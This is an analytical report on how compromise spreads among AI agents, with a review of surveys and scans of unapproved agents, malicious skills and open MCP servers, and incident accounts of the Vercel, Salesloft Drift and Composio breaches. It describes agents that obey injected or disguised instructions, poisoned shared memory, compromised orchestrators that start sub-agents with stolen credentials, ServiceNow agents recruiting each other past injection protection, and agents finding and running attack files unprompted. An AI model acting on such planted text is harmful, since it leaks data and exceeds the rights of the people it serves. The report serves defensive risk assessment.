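Suppose a compromised assistant writes to five others, each has a 30% chance of becoming compromised, and each newly compromised assistant does the same. The first assistant passes the text to 1.5 others on average, they pass it to 2.25, and the tenth generation has about 58 agents. Halving the chance to 15% lowers the average to 0.75, and an outbreak that could have taken over the fleet instead reaches 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4 agents on average, including the first. Even at 30%, about a third of outbreaks die out while they are still small, since the first few agents may happen to infect nobody. In a real fleet, growth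 also slows once many of the agents that receive the text already have it.

By this measure, Cohen's email worm grows if a compromised assistant writes more than about five emails before somebody cleans it up, provided the recipients use similar assistants. Zhang and colleagues assume that every OpenClaw agent meets the same number of others, five per cycle. They multiply this by the success rates from their experiments and get 4.2 new infections per cycle for MiniMax-M2.5 and 2.0 for Kimi K2.5.

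In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) worked out the exact threshold for a simple case. They simulated up to a million agents that could view images, and gave one of them an image altered to make models produce harmful answers. In each round, the agents pair up at random, and one agent in each pair asks the other a question and shows it an image. An infected questioner infects its partner with probability β, and an infected agent recovers with probability γ.

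Let c be the share of agents that are infected. Only half the agents ask questions in a round, so new infections add βc(1 − c)/2 to the share, and recoveries subtract γc. When c is close to zero, as it is at the start, the share grows only if β/2 is larger than γ. This is the same threshold as before, because an infected agent stays infected for 1/γ rounds on average and infects β/2 others in each, or β/(2γ) in total. Above the threshold, the share settles at 1 − 2γ/β. If β is 0.8 and γ is 0.1, each infected agent infects four others early on, and the infection settles at 75% of the fleet.

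In the largest simulation, the infection spread from one agent to nearly a million in 27 to 31 rounds. Size gives little protection, because reaching a billion agents would take only about 14 more rounds if every exposure caused infection and no agent recovered. The agents all ran on the same early model, LLaVA-1.5, so one image worked on all of them. A fleet with several models would probably have a lower β.

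### How connections and memory change the threshold

A company can lower the average by cleaning up faster or by letting agents contact fewer others. Zhang and colleagues calculated the effects of both for a population of 40,000 agents. If operators clean 5% of the infected agents in each cycle, the infection settles at 95% to 97% of the population. If they clean half, it settles at 37% to 58%. If they clean half and each agent meets only one other per cycle instead of five, an infection with the average success rate dies out.

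An average can obscure the effect of one very well-connected agent. Suppose 49 sub-agents exchange messages only with an orchestrator, and each message has a 30% chance of compromising its receiver. A compromised sub-agent directly infects 0.3 other agents on average, which looks safe. But the orchestrator writes to the other 48 sub-agents, so over two steps one compromised sub-agent leads to 0.3 × 48 × 0.3 = 4.3 new ones. The infection grows because of the orchestrator, so protecting it would do more than improving any of the 49 sub-agents, even if the orchestrator is already the most secure agent in the fleet.

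The route also affects how far the instructions can travel. In *AgentWorm*, each agent that repeated the instructions reworded them a little, and orders turned into suggestions. The instructions got through 3.0 agents on average in tests that stopped at five. When agents recommended a plugin instead, the harmful instructions stayed in the plugin's file, where no model reworded them, and the average was 4.8.

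A poisoned note in shared memory reaches every agent that reads it, including agents the company adds later. Lee and Tiwari found that their attack succeeded about 20% less often when agents saw only part of the message history than when they shared all of it. Cleaning an agent does little good if it soon reads the same note again.

How long agents keep memories and which ones they retrieve therefore help determine the threshold. In Gu and colleagues' simulation, each agent keeps a limited album of recent pictures and recovers when newer ones push the harmful image out, so a longer album means slower recovery. Lee and Tiwari simulated a small town in which agents recalled only three memories at a time. The infection spread to all 50 residents in about 11 turns if the malicious text also tricked agents into rating it as important. Without that trick, agents stopped recalling the text and the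 infection soon disappeared.

### Agents that start other agents

An orchestrator that starts a sub-agent mid-task often has to give it some authority, such as a key to a database. If the orchestrator is compromised, the attacker doesn't have to persuade the new agent, which starts with the attacker's goal as its task and working credentials to pursue it. Because the new agent's chance of infection is close to 100%, the number of compromised agents passes the threshold for growth if each one starts just two others.

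*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) demonstrates such a handover. The researchers told an agent to take credentials from a test server and start a sub-agent to continue the job. The sub-agent received the credentials and an objective, and chose how to achieve it. It had all the access the first agent had gained, without having broken into anything itself.

New agents can also defeat safeguards that rely on counting. Suppose ten agents vote on whether to release a payment, and one is compromised. The other nine outvote it. But if it can start nine helpers and the system lets them vote, the attacker controls ten of 19 votes. Yang and colleagues point out that a claim such as "safe as long as most agents are honest" is incomplete until someone specifies who may join and what trust a new agent inherits. They treat this as an open problem.

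### Whether newer models resist

Some of these studies test the same attack on older and newer models. Lee and Tiwari, for example, compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-4o, but both are now old. Triedman and colleagues used models from 2024, and Lupinacci and colleagues used models available in July 2025. *AgentWorm* is more recent, but the five models it tests are MiniMax-M2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and Nemotron-3-Super, none from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

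In the newest tests of those companies' products, Wang and Mannby's planted orders failed wherever they tried them, even though the same products often accepted forged records.

This is consistent with the older results. Earlier prompt injections already failed at least 99% of the time against the teams that Triedman and colleagues tested, while the fake error message often worked. *AgentWorm* similarly presents its instructions as routine set-up steps. Models seem to have become good at refusing text that looks like an attack, but much less good at questioning text that looks like part of the job. Success rates have probably fallen for open commands to the strongest models. Nobody has published a comparable test of disguised commands on the leading companies' current models, and the 40% to 84% success rates in *AgentWorm* give no reason to assume the problem has gone away.

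*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes a worm that spreads between different agent programs through the files they store, with no human involved. In *Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) let an attacker talk to one robot in a simulated team and measured how far the others followed it. In the fastest case, the attack compromised all the robots after three rounds. Because the models ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, this best case for the attacker doesn't show how well the newer models held up.

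There is less evidence on commercial assistants that handle office data. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) reports that an email could make Google's Gemini assistant send the subject line of another email to an outside server. The researchers explain how an attacker might turn this into a worm, but they demonstrated only the theft.

### What the laboratories leave out

Laboratory systems usually give the attacker something valuable to reach. Triedman's teams included an agent that runs code, and Lupinacci's second agent had a command line. Many companies have no reason to connect such an agent to the one that reads customers' mail. The tests with a restricted tool show how much the attacker's reach matters, and so does a variation of *AgentWorm* in which Zhang and colleagues turned on OpenClaw's option to run tools in an isolated container. The agent could then no longer change its own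 start-up instructions, and the attack never succeeded.

The experiments also left out people. Zhang and colleagues let the agents talk without human intervention, and they acknowledge that in a real channel someone might notice an odd request to change an agent's settings. Other messages would also compete for the agent's attention. The researchers expect real infections to spread more slowly and succeed less often at each step. In Lupinacci's tests, a log of commands would have recorded the malware installation, but nobody acted as a security team reading it.

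These studies did not measure how often a human reviewer stops an attack, so it is hard to say how much human approval would help. Approval also only works if people keep using it. Zhang and colleagues cite an OpenClaw user who reported spending 20 to 30 minutes a day approving commands and then loosened the approval setting.

The experiments' largest omission is probably how an attacker first reaches an agent. Triedman and colleagues had the user ask for the malicious file. Lupinacci and colleagues placed the hidden command next to relevant text so that the agent would find it, and Zhang and colleagues started with one agent already infected. The reported success rates therefore apply only once the attack has reached an agent. If a malicious email works 60% of the time when an agent opens it, but agents open only one in 200 such emails, each email sent has a 0.3% chance of success.

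A 0.3% success rate would still give little protection to a company that an attacker can email as often as they like. If the attempts are independent, a thousand emails give a 95% chance of at least one success. Real attempts would not be fully independent, since a filter that catches one copy will probably catch the next. Agents may also find an attack that nobody directed them to. In one of Triedman's AutoGen runs, a user asked only for a description of a harmless file. The agents described it, then explored the folder, found one of the researchers' attack files and ran it.

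Laboratory tests can also underestimate the danger. Zhang and colleagues used fixed message templates and did not adapt them to each model, but an attacker targeting a particular company could keep rewriting the message until it worked.

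## Surveys and scans: how common unapproved agents, unsafe plugins and loose settings are

Surveys and scans try to count how many companies have a weak agent, which the experiments could not do because they began with one already in place. The quality of the counts varies a good deal. Most figures on unapproved agents come from firms that sell protection against them. University researchers have done much more work on plugins, because anyone can download the contents of a public marketplace. Loose settings are the hardest to count, because outsiders can see only the servers that a company has left open to the internet.

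### Unapproved agents

Reco, which sells AI security software, analysed telemetry (records its platform collects automatically) from large enterprises. *Four in Five AI Tools Run with No IT Oversight, Research Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that 80% of the AI tools ran without IT oversight. Reco also estimated that small and medium-sized businesses have 414 unsanctioned tools per 1,000 employees, but if the telemetry came from large enterprises, that figure must rest on other data or on extrapolation. Telemetry can reveal tools that managers don't know about and so couldn't report in a questionnaire. But companies that use a product for finding such tools may have more of them than other companies, or may monitor them more closely.

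The figure of 414 per 1,000 employees counts tools, so the number of unapproved agents could be far lower or far higher. A grammar checker that uses a language model counts as a tool but takes no actions. An automation service counts as one tool, even if staff have set up 200 agents in it. Adding up companies' totals can also count the same product many times. If twenty firms with 50 employees each all use the same 20 products without approval, that comes to 400 unapproved tools per 1,000 employees but only 20 different products.

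The 80% is just as hard to interpret. If everyone at a company works with two approved assistants and one person once tried eight other apps, IT has no oversight of 80% of the company's tools, although hardly any work goes through those eight. One of them might still hold a token for that person's whole mailbox, but the percentage would be the same if none did.

Veeam, which sells backup and data-protection software, surveyed organisations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Gibson (2026), in *Unmanaged AI poses new ‘shadow agent’ crisis*, reports that 70% said automated AI workflows were handling sensitive data without full oversight, and 67% said employees were creating autonomous AI workflows that IT could not fully track. In Germany, the figures were 81% and 79%.

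A company can truthfully answer yes to such a question because of a single workflow, and large companies have many. If each workflow independently has a 1% chance of lacking full oversight, a company with 120 workflows has a 1 − 0.99¹²⁰ ≈ 70% chance of having at least one that lacks it. Veeam's result would therefore fit companies that supervise nearly all their workflows as well as companies that supervise almost none. The survey also did not measure what an attacker could reach from an unsupervised workflow.

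Both vendors describe the problem in a way that suits their products. Reco's chief executive blames agents that act through existing permissions and OAuth grants, which Reco's software is meant to govern. Veeam's regional manager argues that controlling thousands of agents one by one doesn't scale, and that companies should secure their data instead. The numbers may still be right, and unapproved agents are probably common, since staff can connect one with a click. But the figures are too imprecise to support a claim like "four in five agents are unapproved".

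### What IBM's $670,000 compares

Data breaches cost an average of $670,000 more at organisations with high levels of unapproved AI, or "shadow AI", than at organisations with low levels or none. The figure comes from IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), and Help Net Security's *Average global data breach cost now $4.44 million* (2025) explains the comparison. ASIS International's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop* (2025) gives a smaller figure from the same IBM report, which compares incidents instead of organisations. Incidents that involved shadow AI cost about $200,000 more on average.

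The newest edition covers 602 organisations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducted the study, and IBM, which sells security products, sponsored and analysed it. Neither IBM's press release (2026) nor its article on the findings, *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), repeats the $670,000 figure. *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Donelson, reports that the share of incidents involving shadow AI rose from 20% to 43%, and that these incidents cost an average of $5.39 million, against $4.99 million for all breaches.

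The $400,000 difference understates the gap because the average for all breaches includes the ones with shadow AI. If those make up 43% of all breaches in the study, the others cost about $4.69 million on average, and the difference is $700,000. The same calculation for the year before gives about $240,000. The new difference happens to be close to the older figure of $670,000, but that figure comes from last year's comparison of organisations, so it measures something else and is not current.

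None of these differences shows what a company would save by removing its unapproved AI. Suppose half of all companies are large and half are small, a breach costs a large company $6 million and a small one $4 million, and shadow AI makes no difference to either. If two thirds of the large companies and one third of the small ones have a lot of shadow AI, breaches will cost about $670,000 more on average at the companies with a lot of it, entirely because more of those companies are large. An expensive breach could also lead investigators to find more unapproved tools, because they look through more systems when they spend months on a case.

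IBM's sample also cannot show whether shadow AI makes a breach more likely, because it has no comparison group of similar companies that were not breached. The rise from 20% to 43% may partly reflect investigators having learned to look for shadow AI. The term covers any unauthorised use of AI, including an employee pasting a contract into a chatbot, so the 43% is not the share of incidents involving agents. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports that more than two thirds of the organisations had no governance processes to limit shadow AI, which suggests that few could have counted their unapproved agents if IBM had asked.

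### Vulnerable skills and malicious ones

Researchers can inspect plugins directly. Most have studied skills, which are packages of written instructions for an agent, often with scripts that run on the user's computer. Marketplaces for skills grew very quickly after Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, analysed 31,132 skills from two marketplaces in December 2025 and found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of them. Two automatic scanners first searched each skill for suspicious code, hidden text and manipulative wording. A language model then classified every skill that either scanner had flagged. To check the method, two researchers labelled 200 skills by hand without seeing its results. The method correctly flagged 52 of these skills as vulnerable, wrongly flagged eight and missed 11. Of the eight false alarms,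 four were security tools, which have to touch sensitive files to do their job, two were programs that contact their makers for updates or usage statistics, and two were documents that showed dangerous code as a warning. Because the model's classifications sometimes changed when the team repeated or reworded the question, the team put the true share of vulnerable skills between 23% and 30%.

"Vulnerability" here covers deliberately harmful code, carelessly written code, and patterns that could become harmful. For instance, a skill that always downloads the latest version of an outside package counts, because an attacker who takes over the package could publish a harmful version. Liu and colleagues found that 5.2% of skills had more serious patterns, which they thought strongly suggested malicious intent.

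*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by partly the same team, found far fewer skills that it could prove malicious. The team collected 98,380 skills from the same two marketplaces in January 2026, and their scan flagged 4,287 (4.4%). They ran each flagged skill in an isolated environment that contained fake passwords and keys, and recorded what it did. Of these, 762 did something suspicious, and two reviewers confirmed 157 as malicious, which is 0.16% of the collection. A single actor, who imitated well-known brands, had published more than half of the 157.

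Only one in 27 flagged skills was provably malicious, even though the scan passed about 96% of the skills that weren't. When malicious skills are this rare, even a fairly selective scanner will mostly flag harmless ones.

The 157 confirmed skills are a minimum. Liu and colleagues re-examined a tenth of the flagged skills they had not confirmed and found that 1.9% were attacks the test had missed. At that rate, all the unconfirmed skills together would add about 80 to the total. Another 93.2% of the sample contained code that waits for a trigger, which did not come during the 60-second test. It is unknown how much of that code was harmful, so the true share of malicious skills could be well above 0.16%.

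Three other teams scanned large collections of skills with different methods. *MalSkills* (2026) covers about 150,000 skills in seven marketplaces and reports 620 as suspicious, of which reviewers confirmed 400. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) reports 131 confirmed cases among 134,934 skills from three marketplaces. In *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), Koc, Rivera and colleagues published the verdicts that ClawHub, the marketplace for the OpenClaw assistant, gave 67,453 skills. They work for the OpenClaw Foundation and for NVIDIA, which makes one of ClawHub's scanners.

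| Scan | Skills | Vulnerable or suspicious | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, *Agent Skills in the Wild* | 31,132 | 26.1% | – |
| Liu and colleagues, *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 | 4.4% | 0.16% |
| *MalSkills* | about 150,000 | 0.4% | 0.27% |
| *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* | 134,934 | – | 0.10% |
| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 | 38.1% | 0.31% |

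The share of suspicious skills varies almost a hundredfold, while the share of malicious ones stays between 0.1% and 0.3%. The agreement on malicious skills is weaker evidence than it seems, because the marketplaces overlap and a language model, not human reviewers, judged the skills on ClawHub. The malicious share can also be much higher for a time. An earlier audit by the security firm Koi Research, described by Koc and colleagues, found 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 then on ClawHub, or 12%.

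If 0.2% of skills were malicious and a company's staff installed 30 at random, the chance of installing at least one malicious skill would be 1 − 0.998³⁰, or about 6%. With 300 skills, it would be 45%. But staff don't choose at random. They may stick to popular skills, which would lower the risk, though an attacker may imitate a famous brand to get them to install a malicious one.

The larger shares matter too, because a carelessly written skill can be a weak link even if its author meant no harm. Installing a malicious skill lets an attacker in right away, but a careless one still leaves an opening for a future attacker.

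### A skill that stole keys

One of the 157 confirmed cases was Flow Nexus, which was presented as a tool for automating workflows. It searched the folders where login keys are usually stored, collected other secret keys from the program's settings, and sent what it found to an address that looked like an analytics service. Liu and colleagues also describe an email skill that sent the attacker a hidden copy of every message.

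With the stolen keys, the attacker can reach systems beyond the agent that installed the skill. If the skill copies a key to the company's cloud account from a developer's laptop, the attacker still has that key after the skill is removed. An agent with no access to the cloud account could therefore be the weak link, because the skill ran on a computer that held the key.

A malicious skill may also do its advertised job. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* describes one that passed financial queries through a server the attacker controlled. The attacker could read which shares and portfolios users had asked about, along with any tokens in the requests. Users still got their answers, so testing whether the skill worked would not have revealed a problem.

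In the follow-up by Liu and colleagues, 84% of the harmful elements were in the skills' written instructions and less than 9% in scripts. An antivirus program that inspects only executable code would miss most of them.

### Why scanners disagree

A company can look up scan results to check whether a skill is safe, but the results depend heavily on the scanner. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) collected 238,180 skills, the largest set so far. The share that failed ranged from 3.8% to 41.9%, depending on the scanner and the marketplace. Of the 27,111 skills that five scanners had all examined, 8,402 were flagged by at least one scanner and only 33 by all five.

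Scanners disagree partly because they look for different things. On ClawHub, VirusTotal, which combines about 70 antivirus engines, flagged 150 of the 206 skills that a language model judged malicious. NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which assesses what a skill's instructions would allow an agent to do, flagged only 14 of those 206 but 75% of the skills the model judged suspicious. Koc and colleagues conclude that a marketplace should combine several scanners. But their figures can't show which scanner is more accurate, because the model had seen the scanners' results when it gave its verdicts.

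Other alarms are mistakes. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) documents a library of skills for researchers, whose makers publish their scan results and warn that these are not a count of vulnerabilities. Three of the scanner's rules flag any skill that reads its own access key and uses it to call its own service, which a skill for querying a scientific database has to do. Scanners also check whether several skills might be dangerous together, but one such check flagged nearly every skill in the library that reads data as a possible relay for stolen information. At least one finding was real, and the makers had already fixed it.

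Holzbauer and colleagues tried to remove such mistakes by looking at the software project around each skill. A skill that asks for cloud credentials looks suspicious on its own, but much less so inside a well-documented project for managing cloud servers. For 2,887 cases that two scanners had both flagged as serious, they had a language model compare the skill with its project. Fifteen cases, or 0.52%, remained suspicious. Two people then checked 18 projects and judged all of them harmless.

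The 0.52% is the share of suspicious skills among those that scanners had already flagged, not among all skills. The other flagged skills may not all be safe, because an attacker can write a convincing project around a malicious skill, and the model saw only excerpts of each project. The sample also left out ClawHub, where skills carry scripts far more often than elsewhere. Still, the result is good evidence that marketplaces' own figures, which ran as high as 46.8% on ClawHub, greatly overstate how many skills are malicious.

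Scanners miss attacks as well as raising false alarms. *MalSkills* reports 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in three marketplaces that already had scanners or other security checks. Many skills also lack a full set of scan reports. *Skill or Threat?* (2026) started with 1,082 skills that appeared on two marketplaces, and only 386 had reports from all four scanners it compared.

Most scans also examine each skill on its own, at a single moment. Some marketplaces link to skills on GitHub, the code-sharing site, instead of storing them. If a skill's owner renames their GitHub account, a stranger may be able to claim the old name and put something else behind the link. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills exposed this way, one with 2,032 downloads. MCP servers can also change without notice while keeping their names, and *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) is a census of those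 that do. *SkillProbe* (2026) points out that both studies by Liu and colleagues leave out attacks that need several skills. Two skills can each pass a scan and still form an attack path when one agent installs both.

### Servers open to the internet

An MCP server on the open internet should check who is calling. For *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026), Zhou, Zhang and colleagues found servers through two search engines for internet-connected devices, then contacted each one to confirm that it was live. Of 7,973 servers, 40.55% let anyone use their tools without an identity check, 29% required a fixed key, and 30.45% used OAuth.

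Zhou and colleagues looked at a random selection of the open servers. Most were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data, so the share of open servers overstates how many companies are exposed. But a single mistake can expose a company badly. One server, which a company had meant for internal use, let anyone look up more than 5,000 records with customers' names, phone numbers and addresses. The search also understates exposure in one way, because it can't find servers inside company networks. An attacker who has compromised an agent in such a network may be able to use them.

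*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) tested how servers responded to hostile requests. In July 2026, Padilla confirmed that 640 servers were live, tested 414 of them and found 68 vulnerabilities worth reporting, some of which could have exposed databases or internal systems. At most 16% of the tested servers had a vulnerability worth reporting.

This study's headline figure is that 91.8% of the servers lacked OAuth. Some may have required a fixed key instead, so the share without any protection could be lower. In Zhou's data, almost 70% of servers lacked OAuth but only about 41% were open to everyone. Padilla also found that 41.6% of the servers confirmed in one scan had disappeared three days later, and interprets this as a sign that developers put servers online without a security review. Many could equally have been short-lived experiments, which would fit what Zhou and colleagues saw.

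Using OAuth does not guarantee that a server is secure either. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used it, and every one had at least one flaw in how it did so. They had to exclude 316 others because strict company access rules blocked testing, so the result covers the servers that were easiest for a stranger to approach and omits the better-protected ones.

Reco's report includes a smaller scan of 500 MCP servers, which Muncaster summarises. Half of the servers could run commands on the computer they were installed on. Just over a quarter were reachable through a network, and half of those, or roughly one in eight of all the servers, had no authentication. According to the report, 62% of agents can run commands, read files and send data out. Only half of the scanned servers could run commands, so the 62% must refer to a different group or use a broader definition.

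Such scans can't detect internal permissions, so the only evidence about these is what companies report. In IBM's 2026 study, 21% of the organisations had a breach that targeted AI models or applications, and 92% of these lacked proper access controls for AI. Only 40% of all the organisations said they used such controls, which means that roughly half of those without an AI-related breach lacked them too. The gap between 92% and about 50% suggests that access controls help, but a company that has just had a breach is also more likely to decide that its controls were inadequate.

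### Default settings that let agents recruit each other

In November 2025 the security firm AppOmni described a weakness in Now Assist, the AI agents in ServiceNow, a system that many companies use to handle support requests. No count of bad settings would have found it. Three default settings together allowed one agent to enlist another: the language model that ran the agents supported searching for other agents, agents in the same chat channel automatically formed a team, and every newly published agent was visible to its team.

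Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's head of research on cloud software, tested this with two of ServiceNow's standard agents, one that read and categorised support tickets and another that could read, create and change records. Costello set up a user with few rights, who could file tickets but not read other people's, and used that account to file a ticket with instructions hidden in the description. When an administrator asked the first agent to categorise the ticket, it called the second, which copied the contents of a confidential ticket into the one Costello had filed, where the low-rights user could read them.

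ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, AppOmni got agents to give a user administrator rights and to email records out of the company. ServiceNow replied that the agents were behaving as intended, and it clarified its documentation. Costello agreed that it was not a bug, calling it "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options" in The Hacker News (2025). AppOmni sells a product that monitors for such attacks, so it had a reason to publicise the finding. But it demonstrated the attacks in tests, and ServiceNow did not dispute what happened.

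Each setting makes sense by itself. Agents that can find each other finish more tasks, and grouping them into teams automatically saves administrators work. Now Assist agents also run with the rights of the person who started the conversation, which normally stops an employee from using an agent to exceed their own rights. Here an administrator happened to ask about the ticket, so the agents acted on the attacker's text with an administrator's rights. Under the rule of thumb that David C passes on, the agents' rights should have dropped to those of the person who wrote the ticket.

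As in the sales department, two agents can combine badly even when their teams choose the settings carefully. Suppose a support team publishes an agent that reads tickets from anyone but can't change anything, and an operations team publishes one that can change any record but that only administrators can use. The support team relies on its agent having no powerful tools, and the operations team relies on its agent never acting on a stranger's text. Once the agents share a channel, both assumptions are false, even though no setting has changed.

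This makes loose settings hard to survey. A company might have 20 agents, of which three read text from strangers and four others can change records. An auditor who checks whether any single agent has both abilities would count zero badly configured agents, even though up to 12 pairs (3 × 4) could combine those abilities, depending on which agents can contact each other.

AppOmni did not measure how many ServiceNow customers were exposed. Default settings tend to be common because many administrators never change them, but the attack also needs a powerful agent that acts without asking for approval and shares a team with an agent that reads text from strangers.

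### From weak agents to losses

None of these counts measures how often a weak agent leads to a loss. Suppose 1,000 companies each have one unapproved agent. If attackers attempt to compromise 5% of these agents in a year, succeed with 20% of those and reach something valuable through 10% of the compromised agents, one company suffers a loss. If the three figures are 50%, 60% and 50%, 150 companies do. A survey would find 1,000 unapproved agents in both cases.

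The marketplace scans show even less, because they count skills on offer rather than skills in use. The median skill that a stranger could have taken over had 25 downloads. It is unknown how many of those downloads went to companies or what the agents there could reach. Finding 5,000 open customer records also does not show whether anyone had copied them before Zhou and colleagues reported the problem.

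IBM's study comes closest to connecting weaknesses with harm because it examines actual breaches. It lists compromised interfaces, applications or plug-ins as a cause in 27% of the breaches that targeted AI. If breaches targeting AI made up 21% of all the breaches studied, these weaknesses contributed to about 6% of the total, or about 34 breaches. Only some of those would have involved a plug-in, and the study includes no companies without a breach for comparison.

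To estimate how much a weak agent adds to a company's risk, researchers would have to follow similar companies with and without such agents for a year or more and compare their losses. IBM went back to 456 of its 602 organisations in May 2026, but it asked them about their security spending. Insurers may be in a better position, because they have data on customers that make claims and customers that don't. They would still need a list of each customer's agents, which would not include the unapproved ones.

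## Incident reports: breaches that began with one AI tool

Surveys can count unapproved agents, but we only learn what attackers do with them when a company describes a breach. The best-documented case is the April 2026 breach at Vercel, which hosts websites and apps for other companies. Both Vercel and the maker of the AI tool where the attack started have published accounts of it.

### Vercel and one employee's grant

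In June 2025 Context.ai, a small company, launched AI Office Suite, in which agents helped people make presentations, documents and spreadsheets. Users could also let the agents act in their other applications. Vercel was not a customer, but at least one of its employees signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. According to Context.ai's *Security Incident Response Statement* (2026), Vercel's settings appear to have let the employee grant those permissions in the company's Google Workspace, its suite for mail, files and calendars. Vercel's security bulletin (2026) describes the later steps.

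| When | What happened | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| February | Malware on a Context.ai employee's computer stole work logins | Hudson Rock, an outside security firm |
| March | An intruder got into Context.ai's cloud servers | Context.ai |
| March | The intruder stole some users' OAuth tokens | Context.ai, which calls this likely |
| By 19 April | The intruder used one token to enter Vercel's Google Workspace | Context.ai, which says this appears to be so |
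| By 19 April | The intruder took over the employee's Google account, then the employee's Vercel account | Vercel |
| By 19 April | The intruder moved into a Vercel environment and decrypted customers' environment variables | Vercel |

Environment variables are settings that a program reads when it runs, and companies often use them to store the keys to their databases and other services. One employee's click therefore helped expose keys belonging to Vercel's customers, who had no dealings with Context.ai in this matter.

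The first step is the least certain. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Hudson Rock found a Context.ai employee's logins among data stolen by the Lumma Stealer malware, and raised the possibility that the attack began there. Some later accounts treat this as settled. The security company Trend Micro marks the infection as confirmed and cites Context.ai's bulletin among its sources. RH-ISAC, a group through which retailers and hotels share security news, credits the story to an official Vercel statement in *Vercel Discloses Unauthorized Access to Internal Systems; ShinyHunters Claims Responsibility*. But neither Context.ai's statement of 19 April nor Vercel's bulletin mentions the malware. The infection may well have happened without being how the intruder got in.

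Outside firms also disagree with Context.ai about what the employee did. OX Security traces the attack to a Context.ai browser extension that the employee installed. The extension had its own OAuth grant for reading Google Drive files, and Google removed the extension from its store on 27 March. But the app that Vercel told administrators to look for has a different identifier, which fits Context.ai's account better.

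A token normally carries only the permissions a user has granted, and neither company explains how the intruder went from having one to controlling the employee's whole Google account. The intruder's identity is also unknown. Someone using the name of the hacking group ShinyHunters offered to sell the data for $2 million, but an analyst at Google thought the seller was probably an impostor.

CyberScoop, a trade-news site, noted that each company put some of the blame on the other. Both were partly right, because the attack depended on Context.ai losing the token and Vercel allowing such a broad grant. The weak link was the combination of the two. Vercel had not bought anything from Context.ai, so a review of Vercel's suppliers would not have covered the tool. Forrester's *Not A Vendor, Still A Breach* calls this problem a "definition gap".

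Context.ai had noticed the intrusion in March. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike, warned one customer and shut down the servers. It learned only in April, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably taken tokens before the shutdown. Shutting down the servers would not have disabled any stolen tokens.

Vercel has not published the number of customers whose variables the intruder read. It first said that a limited subset of customers was affected, then found a few more accounts when it searched its logs more widely. The same search also found a few customer accounts with signs of a separate compromise that did not seem to have started at Vercel. Vercel closed the case on 16 October.

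### Salesloft Drift: one token for every customer

Eight months before the Vercel breach, attackers used stolen tokens on a much larger scale. Many companies had connected Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent for handling sales enquiries, to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records. Some had also connected it to email accounts.

Between 8 and 18 August 2025, an attacker used Drift's tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts, according to Google's report on the attack, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The attacker then searched the data for passwords and for keys to cloud services. Larsen and colleagues judge that collecting such credentials was the main purpose of the attack.

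In terms of the four lists that engineers make, the Salesforce records were the first round, and whatever the keys in them could open was the second. A company that gave Drift access only to its support cases could still have exposed its cloud account if someone had once pasted a key into a case. By the end of August, Google's incident responders had not seen anyone use the stolen credentials, so the attackers had prepared for the second round, but no one had established that it caused a loss.

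A Google analyst explained in CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* that a single token stolen from Salesloft gave access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift. The attacker therefore did not need to break into each company separately, and used a program to repeat the theft at one organisation after another. Even if all these companies had secured their own agents equally well, they would still have shared this weak point.

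The number of victims is less certain than it looks in later accounts. Google told CyberScoop that it knew of over 700 "potentially impacted" organisations, while Salesforce spoke of a small number of customers. Three months later, Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) dropped the word "potentially" and said that attackers had compromised the business applications of 700 organisations. An organisation whose token the attacker could have used did not necessarily lose anything.

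The estimated scope also grew quickly. Salesloft first indicated that only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce were at risk. Two days after publishing its report, Google added that on 9 August the attacker had also used tokens for Drift's email connection to read a very small number of mailboxes. It then advised all Drift customers to treat every token stored in Drift as stolen.

### Composio: a provider that holds the keys

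Context.ai and Salesloft held tokens to make their own products work, whereas holding tokens is Composio's main business. Developers use Composio to connect their agents to services such as GitHub, Gmail and Slack, so one provider stores credentials for many companies' agents.

Composio (2026) describes a May 2026 attack on its systems in a bulletin updated over several days. The attacker tried many methods, some generated by a language model, and first got into an internal agentic tool that monitored Composio's systems and reported failing connections. The attacker used that tool to reach more privileged automated systems that repaired these failures, and was eventually able to run code in the environment where customers' agents use their tools.

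Composio lists 5,001 leaked connections to GitHub and 41 to all other services, some of which were its own test accounts. Together these were about 0.3% of its active connections, which implies it held roughly 1.7 million. The attacker probably also had access to a temporary store containing 5,241 of the keys that customers use to call Composio itself.

Here too, a later account is more certain than the original. *The Composio Breach* (Kapoor, 2026), an article for the email-security company Material Security, states that the attackers took the 5,241 keys, and adds them to the GitHub connections to get "10,242 doors". Composio says only that access was likely and that these keys had a higher chance of being compromised. The article also starts the story with one stolen Gmail token. Composio reports that the attacker used employees' Gmail tokens to get into secondary systems that emailed login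 links, but it does not place this at the start of the attack. The intruder at Vercel might have used a similar trick to turn a token into a whole account, though nobody has said so.

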